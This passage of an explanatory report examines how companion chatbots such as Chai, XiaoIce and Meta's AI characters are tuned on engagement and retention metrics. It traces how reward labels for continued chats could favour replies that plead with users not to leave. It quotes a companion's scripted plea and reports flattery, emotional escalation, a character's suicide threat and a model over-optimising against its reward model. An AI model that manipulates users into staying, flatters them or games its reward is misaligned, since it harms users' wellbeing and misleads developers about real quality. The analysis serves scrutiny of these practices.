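# Retention metrics, user ratings and clingy companion chatbots

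## How a chatbot learns from ratings and usage

A companion app is a chatbot that a company sells as a friend, a partner or a character to talk to, rather than as a tool for tasks. Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz are among the best known. Large language models, the programs behind nearly all current chatbots, write the replies, and users can often choose the companion's name, looks and personality. Evidence on the apps' effects is mixed. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reviews research that found companions can reduce loneliness, and a randomized trial in which they drew time and energy away from some groups' relationships with other people.

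Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to prolong the chat. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) recreated this in an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, then sent a farewell from a short list, such as "I'm about to take off now." To one group, Jessie replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The researchers scripted that reply, but they took it from their audit of popular companion apps.

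A companion chatbot that begs users to stay may have learned to do so from a company's measurements. Companies that run companion apps can record how users rate replies, whether they write back, how long they stay and whether they return, and can tune the chatbot on those records. The begging could also come from novels in the training data, where lovers often beg each other to stay, from a character description that calls for a needy personality, or from a developer's instruction to discourage users from leaving. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how companies train chatbots.

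### Training a language model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are used to calculate probabilities for what comes next in a text. In the first stage of training, developers feed the model enormous quantities of text and adjust the weights a little at a time so that the word that actually follows becomes more probable. After enough adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. This stage of training doesn't favour a gracious goodbye over a desperate one, so the model produces whichever better fits the preceding text.

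Fine-tuning is a further round of the same training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as saying that it fine-tunes a pre-trained model on a broad set of ideal responses that people have written. For a companion app, the examples might be sample chats in the voice of an affectionate character. If the samples include tearful goodbyes, the model will tend to reproduce them.

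In reinforcement learning, a chatbot learns from scores rather than from examples to copy. The model writes a reply, the reply receives a score called the reward signal, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. People cannot score every practice reply by hand, so developers usually train a separate reward model to predict the score a new reply would receive.

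Suppose a user writes "I have to go now" and the model sometimes answers "Sleep well" and sometimes "Please don't go yet". If the pleading answer earns a higher score on average, further training makes pleading more common, whatever the developers intended. Training uses only the score, which does not show why the user stayed.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

The number can come from explicit or implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a rating the user chooses to give, such as a thumbs-up or a number of stars. Implicit feedback is a signal the company infers from the user's behaviour, such as replying, asking for a different answer, or leaving.

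Users intend explicit ratings as judgements, but most people don't give them, and Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) note in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* that those who do may be unreliable. Implicit signals cover every user and take no extra effort to collect, but developers have to guess what they mean. Pang and colleagues tried several signals of a good reply on Meta's experimental chatbot BlenderBot, including whether the user wrote back, whether the user's next message had at least 20 words, and whether that message sounded joyful. They call all of these coarse proxies. A long message, for example, may show interest, or it may be an angry complaint about the bot's last reply.

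### Session length, retention and churn

Session length is the most immediate measure of engagement, the general term for how much people use a product. It can mean minutes or messages. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a paper from the company behind Chai, use mean conversation length (MCL), the average number of messages that a user sends in a session. For m sessions containing n₁, n₂, … nₘ user messages,

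MCL = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ) / m.

A few very long chats can greatly raise the mean number of messages per session. For example, sessions of 4, 6 and 50 messages have a mean of 20, although two of them ended quickly.

Retention is the share of new users who are still active some days after their first chat. If 1,000 people start on the same day and 120 of them use the app thirty days later, day-30 retention is 12%. Churn is the loss of users who leave for good. Irvine and colleagues describe retention as the overall metric that commercial operators often aim to optimise, but note that measuring it ties up a group of new users, who have to stay on the same chatbot for the whole period. Session length is available within hours, so developers use it as a stand-in. This assumes, as Irvine and colleagues acknowledge, that people who find the replies captivating will both talk for longer and come back.

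Companies want these figures to improve because their income depends on them. Users renew a subscription only while they still want the app, they make in-app purchases only while they are using it, and advertising revenue depends on how many people see the ads. De Freitas and colleagues found that PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and that five of the six apps they audited sold premium extras. The exception was Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, one woman said that her AI boyfriend would block her after a quarrel, and that winning him back used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay. The same incentives apply to a company whose users stay because they enjoy the app, so the incentives are a reason to suspect manipulation, but establishing it takes other evidence.

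### Three routes from a metric to a behaviour

A company can train a chatbot on ratings or continued chats by turning them into a reward signal for reinforcement learning. This changes the model's weights, so every later reply comes from the altered model.

A company can also use the metric to choose among candidate replies, without changing the model's weights. In best-of-N selection, the model generates N replies, a reward model scores each one, and the app sends the one with the highest score. If one candidate in four pleads with the user to stay, and the reward model has learned to favour replies that keep chats going, the companion may plead nearly every time a user tries to leave. If the company switched the selection off, the model would go back to pleading about a quarter of the time. Chai used best-of-N selection with a label for whether the user wrote back.

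Finally, staff can use the metric to decide which version of a product to ship. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions to random groups of users and compares what they do. The versions may differ in their hidden instructions, in a memory feature, or in the whole model. If one version is clingier and its users stay longer, it wins the test, even if nobody set out to build a clingy chatbot. Over many such tests, a product can change in ways that nobody intended.

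Companies may combine the routes. OpenAI used ratings and usage in A/B tests to judge new versions of ChatGPT, and it also added thumbs-up data as a reward signal in its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. The evidence for each route is in a different place, so anyone looking for a cause may need to check the reward signal, the scores of the rejected candidates and the record of past tests.

### Flattery, emotional escalation and holding on

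Complaints about companion apps tend to group together behaviours that different signals would reward. Chen and Hiniker's study helps separate these behaviours. They interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI when they were 18 to 25, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats.

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their own interests. One participant told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it answered that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do." Chatbots most likely learn flattery from explicit ratings, since people tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them. Retention could also reinforce it. The same woman came to trust the companion more and seek its judgement more often, and another participant returned to hers because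 it reliably took her side against her boyfriend.

Emotional escalation means raising the intensity of the relationship faster than the user does. A companion on Character.AI took one participant to an imaginary playground and effectively proposed to her. Such declarations are hard to ignore, so a signal based on replies, long messages or joyful reactions could favour them. Star ratings might too, but only among users who welcome the advance. Other participants in the study complained that companions kept steering the conversation towards sex after they had asked for it to stop.

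Reluctance to let users leave is the behaviour that session length could reward most directly, because any reply that draws out one more message after a goodbye lengthens the session. Ratings are a less likely source, because a person on the way out has little reason to rate the reply. Such replies could raise or lower retention. One participant, who had decided to delete her app after an exam, said the farewell conversation made her second-guess the decision, but a user who resents the pressure might not come back.

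Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users." Their study offers better evidence that companions do this than that they were designed to. The researchers had no access to training data, reward signals or company decisions, and some of their cases have other plausible explanations. The most disturbing message in the study, a threat of suicide if the user ended the relationship, came from a character that another user had modelled on a mentally ill figure in a book. Another companion, told that its user was tired of studying, wondered aloud whether he would stop talking to it altogether. That companion ran on ChatGPT, which is a general assistant, not a companion app. Metrics may still have shaped these replies, but the transcripts alone can't establish whether they did.

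### XiaoIce and the length of a conversation

Companies measured companions by conversation length well before the current language models. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old girl, in China in May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives two measures of its success: the number of active users and expected conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in a session. The average rose from 5 for the first version to 19 in August 2015 and 23 a year later, and stayed at 23 through July 2018. Human conversations averaged 9 in the team's own comparison.

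The metric influenced several parts of the system. The team ran A/B tests on new components and reported the gains in CPS; a module that decided when to change the subject raised it by 0.5 in a month. The team trained the program that ranked candidate replies on examples rated on a three-level scale. A reply scored 0 if it was irrelevant or lacked empathy and so was likely to end the conversation, and 2 if it was likely to keep the conversation going. For comments on users' photographs, the team derived the higher ratings automatically from how often users had followed up, a form of what is now called implicit feedback.

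One published chat shows what this meant at the end of an evening. The user wrote "Ah! Boring" and later said he was going to bed. XiaoIce at first let him go, but he asked one more question, and soon the bot was offering to send him a song. Zhou and colleagues present the new topic as a success of the subject-changing module, which had detected that the user was about to end the conversation. The example is mild, since XiaoIce didn't plead and the user thanked it for the song, but the system still treated a sign that he was leaving as a problem to solve.

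The team foresaw that a chatbot might game its metric. A bland question such as "what do you mean?" can extend a chat while driving people away over time, so they averaged CPS over one to six months. They also accepted features, such as weather reports, that shortened sessions by handling requests quickly. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that other information systems treat turns per session as a short-term signal and use sessions per user to measure long-term engagement. The two diverged for XiaoIce when a new empathy module left CPS roughly unchanged in a test on Weibo while active users there grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Zhou and colleagues also worried about addiction, and they set a 30-minute timeout on each session after recording a text conversation of more than 29 hours.

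### What would show that a metric was the cause

The company behind XiaoIce sought long conversations and got them, but so much else changed between versions that the effect on the replies is unclear. Showing that training on conversation length causes clinging would require testing one model before and after that training, with the same messages both times. The messages should include goodbyes, and judges who do not know which version they are reading should count the replies that use guilt or pressure. Another copy of the model, given the same amount of training on an unrelated signal, would show whether any training has the same effect.

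Pang and colleagues used a similar design, but with selection instead of training. They kept the BlenderBot model fixed, generated 20 candidate replies to each message, and used classifiers trained on different implicit signals to choose among them. Of the original model's replies, 17% were controversial and 9% unfriendly. Selecting for replies likely to get an answer raised those figures to 24.5% and 12.5%. Selecting for replies likely to draw a joyful response of at least five words lowered them to 8.5% and 6%. Choosing the model's most probable candidate gave 16% and 7%, so picking from a pool does not explain the increase. The researchers suggest that users are more likely to answer provocative replies. Human judges did not prefer the replies selected for getting an answer.

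By contrast, most of the increase in replies that sought information from the user came without any engagement signal. The share of these replies, which seem similar to the endless follow-up questions that Chen and Hiniker's participants described, rose from 32.5% to 47.5% under the "user replied" signal. But in the same control, choosing the most probable candidate had already raised it to 43%. A study without that control would have attributed the whole increase to the metric.

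Pang and colleagues used a language model to classify the replies, and its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time. They did not measure flattery or look at farewells. Anyone with access to a commercial app's reward model could run the nearest equivalent test by comparing its scores for a plain goodbye and a pleading one.

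## Chai: a companion tuned on whether the user writes back

Chai is an app for chatting with characters that other users have made. A user gives a character a name, a picture and a description, and a language model plays the part. William Beauchamp, who previously ran an algorithmic trading company, founded Chai Research to build the app. In 2023 the company published the fullest public account of an engagement reward in a companion app. Irvine and colleagues gave the formulas, labels and results of tests on live users, and released the models, code and anonymised conversations.

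Outsiders could therefore compare the scores that one of Chai's reward models gives a plain goodbye and a pleading one. The paper does not examine farewells, so any claim about how the system handled them is an inference from its scoring rules.

### Fine-tuning on fiction

The researchers began by fine-tuning GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion weights, on novels and other literature. They found that ordinary conversation data led to bland replies, while fiction, with its dialogue and screenplays, made them more captivating. The same model played every character in the app, from mentors to figures from stories.

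The model's training data included novels, so it could probably write pleading replies before it had received any feedback from users. A pleading reply in the 2023 app would therefore not by itself be evidence that the model had been tuned on engagement.

### What Chai measured

Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot should above all be engaging, and that users' behaviour is a better guide to this than paid judges. Judges are slow and expensive, and can struggle to rank replies by how engaging they are. The researchers relied mainly on mean conversation length (user messages divided by sessions) and defined two other short-term measures.

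The app has a button that asks for a different answer to the same message, which gives a retry rate:

retry rate = replies that users regenerated at least once / all replies.

The app also asks users to rate some replies from one to four stars. For a threshold of S stars,

S-star rate = ratings of S stars or more / all ratings.

On its engineering blog, Chai calls day-30 retention its "north star metric" and counts new users as retained if they send at least one message on day 30.

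On 25 October 2022 the app hosted 531,044 conversations in which the user replied at least once. Half had ten messages or fewer, counting both sides, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. To keep the longest chats from distorting the average length, Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages.

That choice makes the measure steadier but leaves out the people who chatted most. A conversation that grew from 90 messages to 110 would drop out of the average. The published gains in length show ordinary chats getting longer, but they provide little evidence about the heaviest users, who are the most likely to have trouble leaving.

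Users who didn't pay could send or receive at most 70 messages a day. The data contain a jump in the number of conversations of exactly that length, because many people used the whole allowance on one character. Anything that made a chat longer also brought free users closer to having to pay to continue.

### The label rule

A reward model needs examples of good and bad replies, and Chai took them from what users did. According to its blog, the team looked for signs that a reply was bad, since no single measure captures what makes one engaging. The signs were that a user retried the reply, edited it (which Chai interprets as serious frustration) or ended the conversation. At the time, the app was sending more than 70 million replies a day. Users retried about 20% of them, edited 3% and rated 1%. About 6 million replies a day were the last in their conversation.

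The continuation label works as follows. Take a conversation in which the chatbot sent L replies, and number them from 1 to L. Choose a whole number K, the number of further messages the user must send for a reply to count as engaging. Then

label of reply i = 1, if i is at most L − K;

label of reply i = 0, if i is greater than L − K.

The last K replies before the user stops get a 0 and all earlier ones get a 1. The paper's formula gives both values to reply L − K + 1, but the accompanying text makes clear that it should get a 0. By Chai's figures, a conversation had about 11 replies. At that length, only the last reply would get a 0 with K = 1, and the last two would with K = 2.

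Chai's blog phrases the test as a question: "Did the model send a message which resulted in the end of a conversation?" This wording implies that the model's message caused the conversation to end, but people also stop chatting because dinner is ready, they have run out of free messages or they have fallen asleep. In each case, the last reply gets a 0. The label also ignores what the user wrote next, so an insult counts as much as a declaration of love.

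The retry label is 0 if the user asked for another version of the reply and 1 otherwise. A third label combines the two, so a reply gets 1 only if the user kept chatting and did not ask for another version.

The researchers trained small language models from the GPT-2 family, most often one with 124 million weights, to predict these labels. Such a reward model reads a candidate reply together with the recent conversation and estimates the probability that the reply would get a 1:

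R(reply) = P(label = 1 | reply, conversation so far).

### Choosing one reply out of four

Chai used the reward model to pick the best of four candidate replies that GPT-J generated for each message, a method called best-of-N selection. This left the chatbot's weights unchanged, and Irvine and colleagues describe the method as a first step towards reinforcement learning, not a substitute for it.

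Raising the number of candidate replies from four to eight increased mean conversation length by 6.9%, and raising it from four to sixteen increased it by about 13.6%. But delays shortened conversations. When the team added an artificial wait of one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and with two seconds they became 6% shorter. Each doubling of the candidates also doubles the computation needed for a reply, and the team settled on four.

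### One goodbye, traced through the rule

Suppose a user writes, "I have to go to bed, good night." The character answers, "Sleep well, talk tomorrow," and the user puts the phone down. The character's reply is the last in the conversation, so it gets a 0, the same label it would have received if it had bored or offended the user.

Now suppose the character answers, "Please don't leave me yet," and the user writes, "Sorry, I really have to." With K = 1, the plea gets a 1 because a message followed it. The user leaves after the character's next reply, so that reply gets the 0. Under this rule, any plea that draws an answer scores higher than a kind farewell after which the user leaves.

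K = 2 is stricter because the plea needs two more messages from the user to get a 1. If the user apologizes once and then goes silent, the plea gets a 0, the same as the kind farewell. But if the character answers the apology with another plea and the user writes one last "good night!!", the first plea gets a 1. Irvine and colleagues found that K = 2 lengthened conversations more than K = 1, and that going beyond 2 didn't help. The combined label makes little difference here, since a user who is leaving has little reason to request a second version of the goodbye.

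The labels only matter if the reward model learns the difference. Most goodbyes end the conversation whatever the character says, so all four candidates would probably get low scores. But the app sends the highest-scoring one, however low its score. If the reward model gave a kind farewell a 10% chance of an answer and a plea a 20% chance (both figures are invented), the app would send the plea whenever it was among the candidates.

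How often that happens depends on the chatbot. If a share p of its candidate replies to a goodbye are pleas, the chance that at least one of N candidates is a plea is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each candidate reply has a 5% chance of containing a plea, the chance that at least one does is about 19% with four candidates and 56% with sixteen. Selecting among four candidates could therefore make pleading almost four times as common without any change to the model, though it could not produce a plea from a chatbot that never writes one.

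All this is inferred from the rule. Whether it happened depends on how often pleas draw answers, which De Freitas and colleagues later measured in experiments, and on whether a small reward model learned this. Goodbyes are rare in the training data. Most of it is ordinary exchanges, where a 1 usually means only that the user found something to respond to. The reward model may have learned a cruder pattern, such as questions tending to get answers. That would be enough to produce a character that answers "good night" by asking what the user is doing tomorrow.

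### Longer chats and returning users

Chai tested its reward models on live users in two ways. In the quick test, random groups of new and existing users got the chatbot with or without selection, and the team compared mean conversation length over the next twelve hours, or longer if there were too few sessions. The gain grew with training data, reaching about 50% at 24 million labelled replies. Part of that gain came from letting the reward model read more of the conversation. With 12 million labelled replies, the continuation label lengthened conversations by 51% and the retry label by 21%, so the quick test alone favoured continuation.

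The slower test changed the picture. The team gave four groups of new users the same chatbot for thirty days, one group without selection and the others with reward models for the three labels. These are the changes relative to the group without selection:

| Label the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User carries on chatting | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
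| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The retention figures are relative. If 10 in every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 without selection, a gain of 30.3% raises that to about 13. Irvine and colleagues do not publish the actual percentages of users who were active.

The continuation label produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The retry label hardly lengthened conversations but brought back about twice as many extra users. Choosing a label by conversation length, the usual stand-in for retention, would therefore have meant choosing the one with the weakest long-term result. The gap between the retention gains from continuation (12.1%) and retry (24.7%) is wide enough to take seriously, since their error ranges do not overlap. The ranges for retry alone and for the two labels combined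 (30.3%) do overlap, so it is less certain that adding continuation helped.

The retry rate fell by about 8% in all three groups, so fewer retries can't explain why the retry label did better. The continuation label may have done worse because some replies get an answer without making people want to come back. Pang and colleagues' experiment with BlenderBot fits this, since selecting for replies that users would answer made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly. It seems less likely that the continuation label did worse because it contains more noise from people who stop chatting for unrelated reasons. A noisy label should also have been poor at lengthening conversations, and this one was the best at it. The Chai data cannot settle the matter, because the researchers did not report how the selected replies differed from the rejected ones.

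The result is mixed evidence for the suspicion that a company like Chai would train its characters to cling. A company that follows retention has less reason to reward continuation on its own, and a farewell that annoys people may drive away more users than it keeps. But selecting for continuation alone still raised retention by 12%, so it did not drive people away within a month, and the best result in Chai's blog came from a joint label that included continuation.

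Selection very probably caused the longer chats and the higher retention, because the groups were random and large (at least 10,000 new users each, according to the paper's design). The write-up is less careful than the experiment. The abstract claims that selection lengthened conversations by up to 70% and that this "translates to" a retention gain of more than 30%, but the model with the 30.3% gain lengthened them by 16.8%. The paper also has the placeholder "X%" where it should give the size of the improvement from K = 2.

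### Star ratings

Chai also tried to learn from explicit feedback. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies. Users gave four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, three stars to 10.8%, two to 3.1% and one to 1.6%.

The researchers trained three reward models on these ratings, each predicting whether a reply would reach a given number of stars, and compared their effect on conversation length with no selection:

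- Two stars or more: +8.70% (± 2.54).
- Three stars or more: +9.81% (± 2.57).
- Four stars: +1.24% (± 2.47), which is indistinguishable from no effect.

Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding replies users dislike matters more than finding ones they love. The distribution of ratings makes this plausible. Five replies in six get the top mark, so the difference between three and four stars may reflect how generous a user is as much as how good the reply was. One-star ratings are rare and probably mean that something went wrong. The paper doesn't give the size of the training sets for these models, so a shortage of ratings could explain part of the gap between stars and behaviour. Chai's blog reported 700,000 ratings a day, against 14 million retries.

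The researchers did not report how star-based selection affected retention or the content of replies, so the experiment provides no evidence that ratings teach companions to flatter. It does show that a company trying to lengthen conversations on Chai in 2023 had little reason to use four-star ratings, because data on users' behaviour was more plentiful and worked better.

### Training the chatbot itself

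Chai went beyond selection in May 2023, according to a timeline on its own website. The company says it used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights in small steps towards higher scores, to "decrease the probability a chat session ends."

This makes the continuation label a training goal. Chai had justified the change on its blog by saying that a chatbot trained on the reward model's scores can match best-of-N quality while generating only one reply, which is faster and cheaper. The change also affects the argument about goodbyes, because any pleas to stay that reinforcement learning had made more common would remain if the company later removed the reward model.

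The timeline then lists best-of-8 selection and two more training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same message, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Chai credits GRPO with a 15% gain in engagement.

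GRPO, like best-of-N selection, compares replies to the same message with each other. Even if every reply to "good night" has a poor chance of keeping the user, the one with the best chance still scores above the average, and training makes it more likely. The reasoning about the traced goodbye would therefore carry over, provided that the reward still depended on whether the chat continued. Chai has said less about its reward signal than it did in 2023. The company's news page announces further reinforcement learning with GRPO and two related methods on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, but the summary doesn't mention a reward signal. The same page lists a talk by a Chai researcher on "optimizing for user retention."

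The timeline lists raising revenue and screentime as a company goal for late 2025. It puts revenue at $70 million a year in 2026.

In June 2026 Chai claimed a 4% gain in day-30 retention. The margin of error on retention in the 2023 experiment was about 4.5 points, so a test of that size could not have distinguished a 4% gain from no gain. Detecting it would take much larger groups, which Chai could assemble from its more than a million daily users.

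All of these gains are company claims, made without a description of how the replies changed. De Freitas and colleagues later found manipulative farewells on Chai, but their audit does not show which part of the training, if any, produced them. By then the app no longer relied on a single model. Chai told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that about 44% of the models it used in September 2025 were its own, 33% were commercial models that had already been fine-tuned and 22% were unmodified commercial models, according to the regulator's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Chai also blends models, sending each user message to one or another of them, so two replies in the same conversation may come from models with different training.

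### Testing a hundred models a week

The thirty-day test was the most informative experiment in the 2023 paper and the slowest. In an interview for Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, Beauchamp said that Chai had cut the wait for results from thirty days to about three hours. Developers inside and outside the company submit a model, the app puts it in front of 5,000 users, and their ratings rank the models by how engaging or entertaining people find them. He said that the team tested 20 to 50 models a day and at least 100 a week, up from three.

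A faster loop lets a small team improve its chatbot quickly, and Beauchamp credits it with much of Chai's progress in the second half of 2024. But a quick test can miss what a slow one shows, as in 2023, when the two gave different answers about which label was better. Beauchamp presented the three-hour ranking as a replacement for thirty-day results, and it may predict retention well if Chai has checked it against them. But a user who enjoys an evening's chat and resents it a week later will already have given it a good rating.

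Beauchamp also said that a typical session lasted 90 minutes and about 150 messages, compared with 70 minutes on TikTok. Conversations in the 2023 data were far shorter, and half had ten messages or fewer. The two figures may not be comparable, though, because a session could include chats with several characters, and the 2023 average excluded conversations as long as 150 messages.

### Beauchamp's defence of engagement

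Beauchamp doesn't hide that Chai optimises for engagement. He argues that engagement is a fair measure of what people get from the app.

His account of how Chai began partly explains this view. He built bots that gave the news and suggested recipes, and nobody used them. Then his sister made a therapist bot, and the next day he found 20 users who had spent an average of 20 minutes on the app. He concluded that people wanted someone to talk to who wouldn't judge them and would reply at three in the morning. He also noticed that "if the AI gave a person a compliment, they would love it," and that compliments are easier to get from an AI than from a person. So he knew users liked flattery before Chai had a reward model, and he saw it as part of what made the product good.

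Comparing Chai with social media, he told Latent Space that someone who has scrolled through videos for forty minutes feels lazy and regrets the lost time, whereas someone who chats with an AI is taking part and feels no remorse. He thinks there is something "intrinsically healthy" about this, and says that users with eating disorders and depression have told the company that its characters help them.

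Some of those users may well be right. But thank-you messages come from satisfied users, and Beauchamp offered no measurements of regret. People who left are best placed to report regret, and a ranking based on current users' ratings doesn't include them. Chen and Hiniker interviewed people who struggled to get away.

He also argues that the market would punish manipulation. "You can't cheat consumers," he said, because people who spend 90 minutes on an app know whether it is any good, and they can try a rival for a day and come back if they get bored. The 2023 results give this some support. Of the two basic labels, the one based on what users rejected improved retention more than the one based on whether they kept typing, as one would expect if people return to replies they like. But easy switching protects a user who is choosing between apps more than one who has said good night and whose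 character has just begged them to stay. The plea acts on the decision to stop, and answering it takes only a few seconds. Retention also counts someone who comes back out of guilt the same as someone who comes back because they enjoyed themselves.

App stores also put commercial pressure on the company. Beauchamp says that the stores rank apps on how many users return the next day, how much they spend and how they rate the app, and that a bad spell can take a long time to undo. A company that ignored these figures would attract fewer new users.

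Beauchamp and two Chai engineers discussed the ethics at greater length in MLST's *Blurring Reality* (2025), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk that Chai paid for to attract engineers. Its listed themes include "engagement optimization and attention hacking". According to a summary on VoiceRank, a podcast site, they discussed what happens when a model trained for engagement starts ending every message with a question, to exploit people's habit of answering. The continuation label would be expected to reward this crude pattern, though the summary does not make clear whether Chai saw it in its own models. Beauchamp compared companions to the dolls that children play with, and argued that shutting down a difficult conversation does more harm than allowing it within limits. In a note reproduced in the summary, the hosts call the episode "essentially a sponsored advert" and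 say that some of the discussion of possible harms was cut in editing.

Chai described fairly weak safeguards to eSafety, the Australian regulator. eSafety found that between July and September 2025, when the app detected self-harm in users' messages, it did not direct them to help but switched them to a model trained to reply that the message was inappropriate. The company had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff working on trust and safety, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. Chai told the regulator that it was introducing a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm and child abuse, and that it has offered no free access in Australia since March 2026. In July 2026, Chai (2026) announced that Apple's App Store was reviewing the app, and Beauchamp called the new version its safest yet.

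Chai tracks some things other than engagement. It told eSafety that it measures how often users discuss prohibited topics, and that it gives its models a "family friendly score" based on how often they produce pornography. A character that begged a user not to go to bed would not affect either figure. The regulator also asked whether the services told users how long they had been chatting. Character.AI said it notified under-18s after an hour, while Chai reported no robust safeguards of this kind inside its app.

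## CharacterFlywheel and other companion models trained on live traffic

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company built the language models behind those characters, in 15 versions between early 2024 and spring 2025. Chai had relied on users' behaviour to train its reward models, but Meta's team took its main reward signal from trained annotators and gave users' behaviour a smaller part. The team's reasons bear on whether training on ratings and continued chats makes a chatbot flattering and clingy.

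### From live chats to the next version

The team started from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose Meta model. It launched the characters publicly on 29 July 2024, after seven earlier versions. From then on, the team used conversations from each released model to train the next one.

Only a fraction of those conversations go into training. Software first removes any that fail privacy and safety checks, then groups the rest by similarity and discards near-duplicates. The team adjusts what remains so that at least 10% of the samples come from the first turn of a conversation and no character supplies more than 3%. It also balances new chats against long-running ones to improve first impressions and "power user retention."

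Annotators then see the character's description, the conversation so far and two candidate replies, and pick the more engaging reply. Some work through logged conversations, while others chat with the character themselves and judge it turn by turn. Annotators also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.

The team trains a preference model to predict these choices. The model gives each reply a score r, and the scores of replies A and B determine the chance that an annotator would choose A:

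P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The predictions go out of date quickly. A preference model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in their own chats only 50% of the time on a batch from that November, no better than chance. The team therefore kept retraining it on new comparisons.

Separate models predict what users will do. One estimates the chance that the user writes again within ten minutes, which Nie and colleagues call p(continue). Others predict a thumbs-up, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-down or written feedback.

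Training has three stages. For fine-tuning, a model writes several replies to each sampled message, and the highest-scoring reply becomes a training example if it meets a minimum score. Chai ran this kind of selection on every message in its app, whereas Meta uses it to build training data. The preference model supplies the main score, and p(continue) and the thumbs-up prediction add to it. Direct preference optimisation then makes small, urgent fixes to safety and style.

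The last stage is reinforcement learning, for which the team first used a version of direct preference optimisation and later switched to GRPO, which Chai also adopted. Training keeps the earlier conversation fixed and adjusts only the final reply, so the reward reflects how an annotator would judge a single reply, not how the conversation turns out.

### Breadth, depth and eight public releases

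Each new version after the launch went through an A/B test lasting a week. The team typically gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, then compared two measures:

breadth = the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group;

depth = total engagement during the week / number of users who were active at all.

Nie and colleagues give the number of messages a user sends as an example of the engagement that depth adds up. Depth can rise without anyone talking more. If five users send 2 messages each and five send 20, the average is 11. If a new version then drives away the five light users, the average among those left is 20. Breadth would fall, so the two figures only make sense together.

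In small user trials before the launch, V2, V3 and V4 raised breadth by less than 1% and depth by 2% to 3%. The team chose V5 to V7 without user trials, relying mainly on annotators' comparisons. At launch, annotators still slightly preferred OpenAI's GPT-4o to V7, which won 46.2% of comparisons against it.

The next table gives the results for the public versions, each measured against the model in use at the time. The margins are rounded 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows how often the preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's on user messages.

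| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate on user traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8, August 2024 | −0.4% (± 1.3) | +3.5% (± 4.4) | 52.2% |
| V9, September 2024 | +1.7% (± 1.0) | +1.4% (± 4.5) | 53.6% |
| V10, September 2024 | +2.1% (± 1.2) | +3.8% (± 3.5) | 63.7% |
| V11, October 2024 | +4.5% (± 1.0) | +18.2% (± 2.5) | 66.5% |
| V12, November 2024 | +0.05% (± 0.4) | −2.9% (± 2.7) | 70.7% |
| V13, January 2025 | +2.1% (± 0.6) | +19.4% (± 2.3) | 58.8% |
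| V14, February 2025 | +8.8% (± 2.4) | +11.2% (± 3.9) | 68.1% |
| V15, March 2025 | +0.4% (± 0.5) | +5.0% (± 1.0) | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their figures show this for only six, because V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 gained more than the margin of error on both measures. Some of the improvement came from pictures rather than conversation. V9 let users ask a character for pictures, and in V10 characters began sending them unprompted, which the team calls the main driver of engagement in that version.

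A week is also a short time to judge a companion chatbot. Chai's thirty-day test reversed the ranking of its two basic labels, and Meta's team reports no results for a comparable period.

### The version that over-optimised

V12 scored well in training but disappointed users. The preference model ranked V12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on messages from users, but only 43.7% of the time on messages from internal testing. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had led V12 to produce replies that the reward model could not score reliably. For later versions, they capped the win rate at 65% and treated 60% as ideal.

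CharacterFlywheel reports that V13 to V15 respected the ceiling. But V14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 had reached 66.5% before the ceiling existed, and it gained 18.2% in depth. The gap between the two sets of messages looks like a better warning sign, since V12's was by far the widest.

The ceiling protects only against training that fails to raise engagement, so it would not have caught a version whose characters raised engagement by begging users to stay.

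### Engagement as goal and as test

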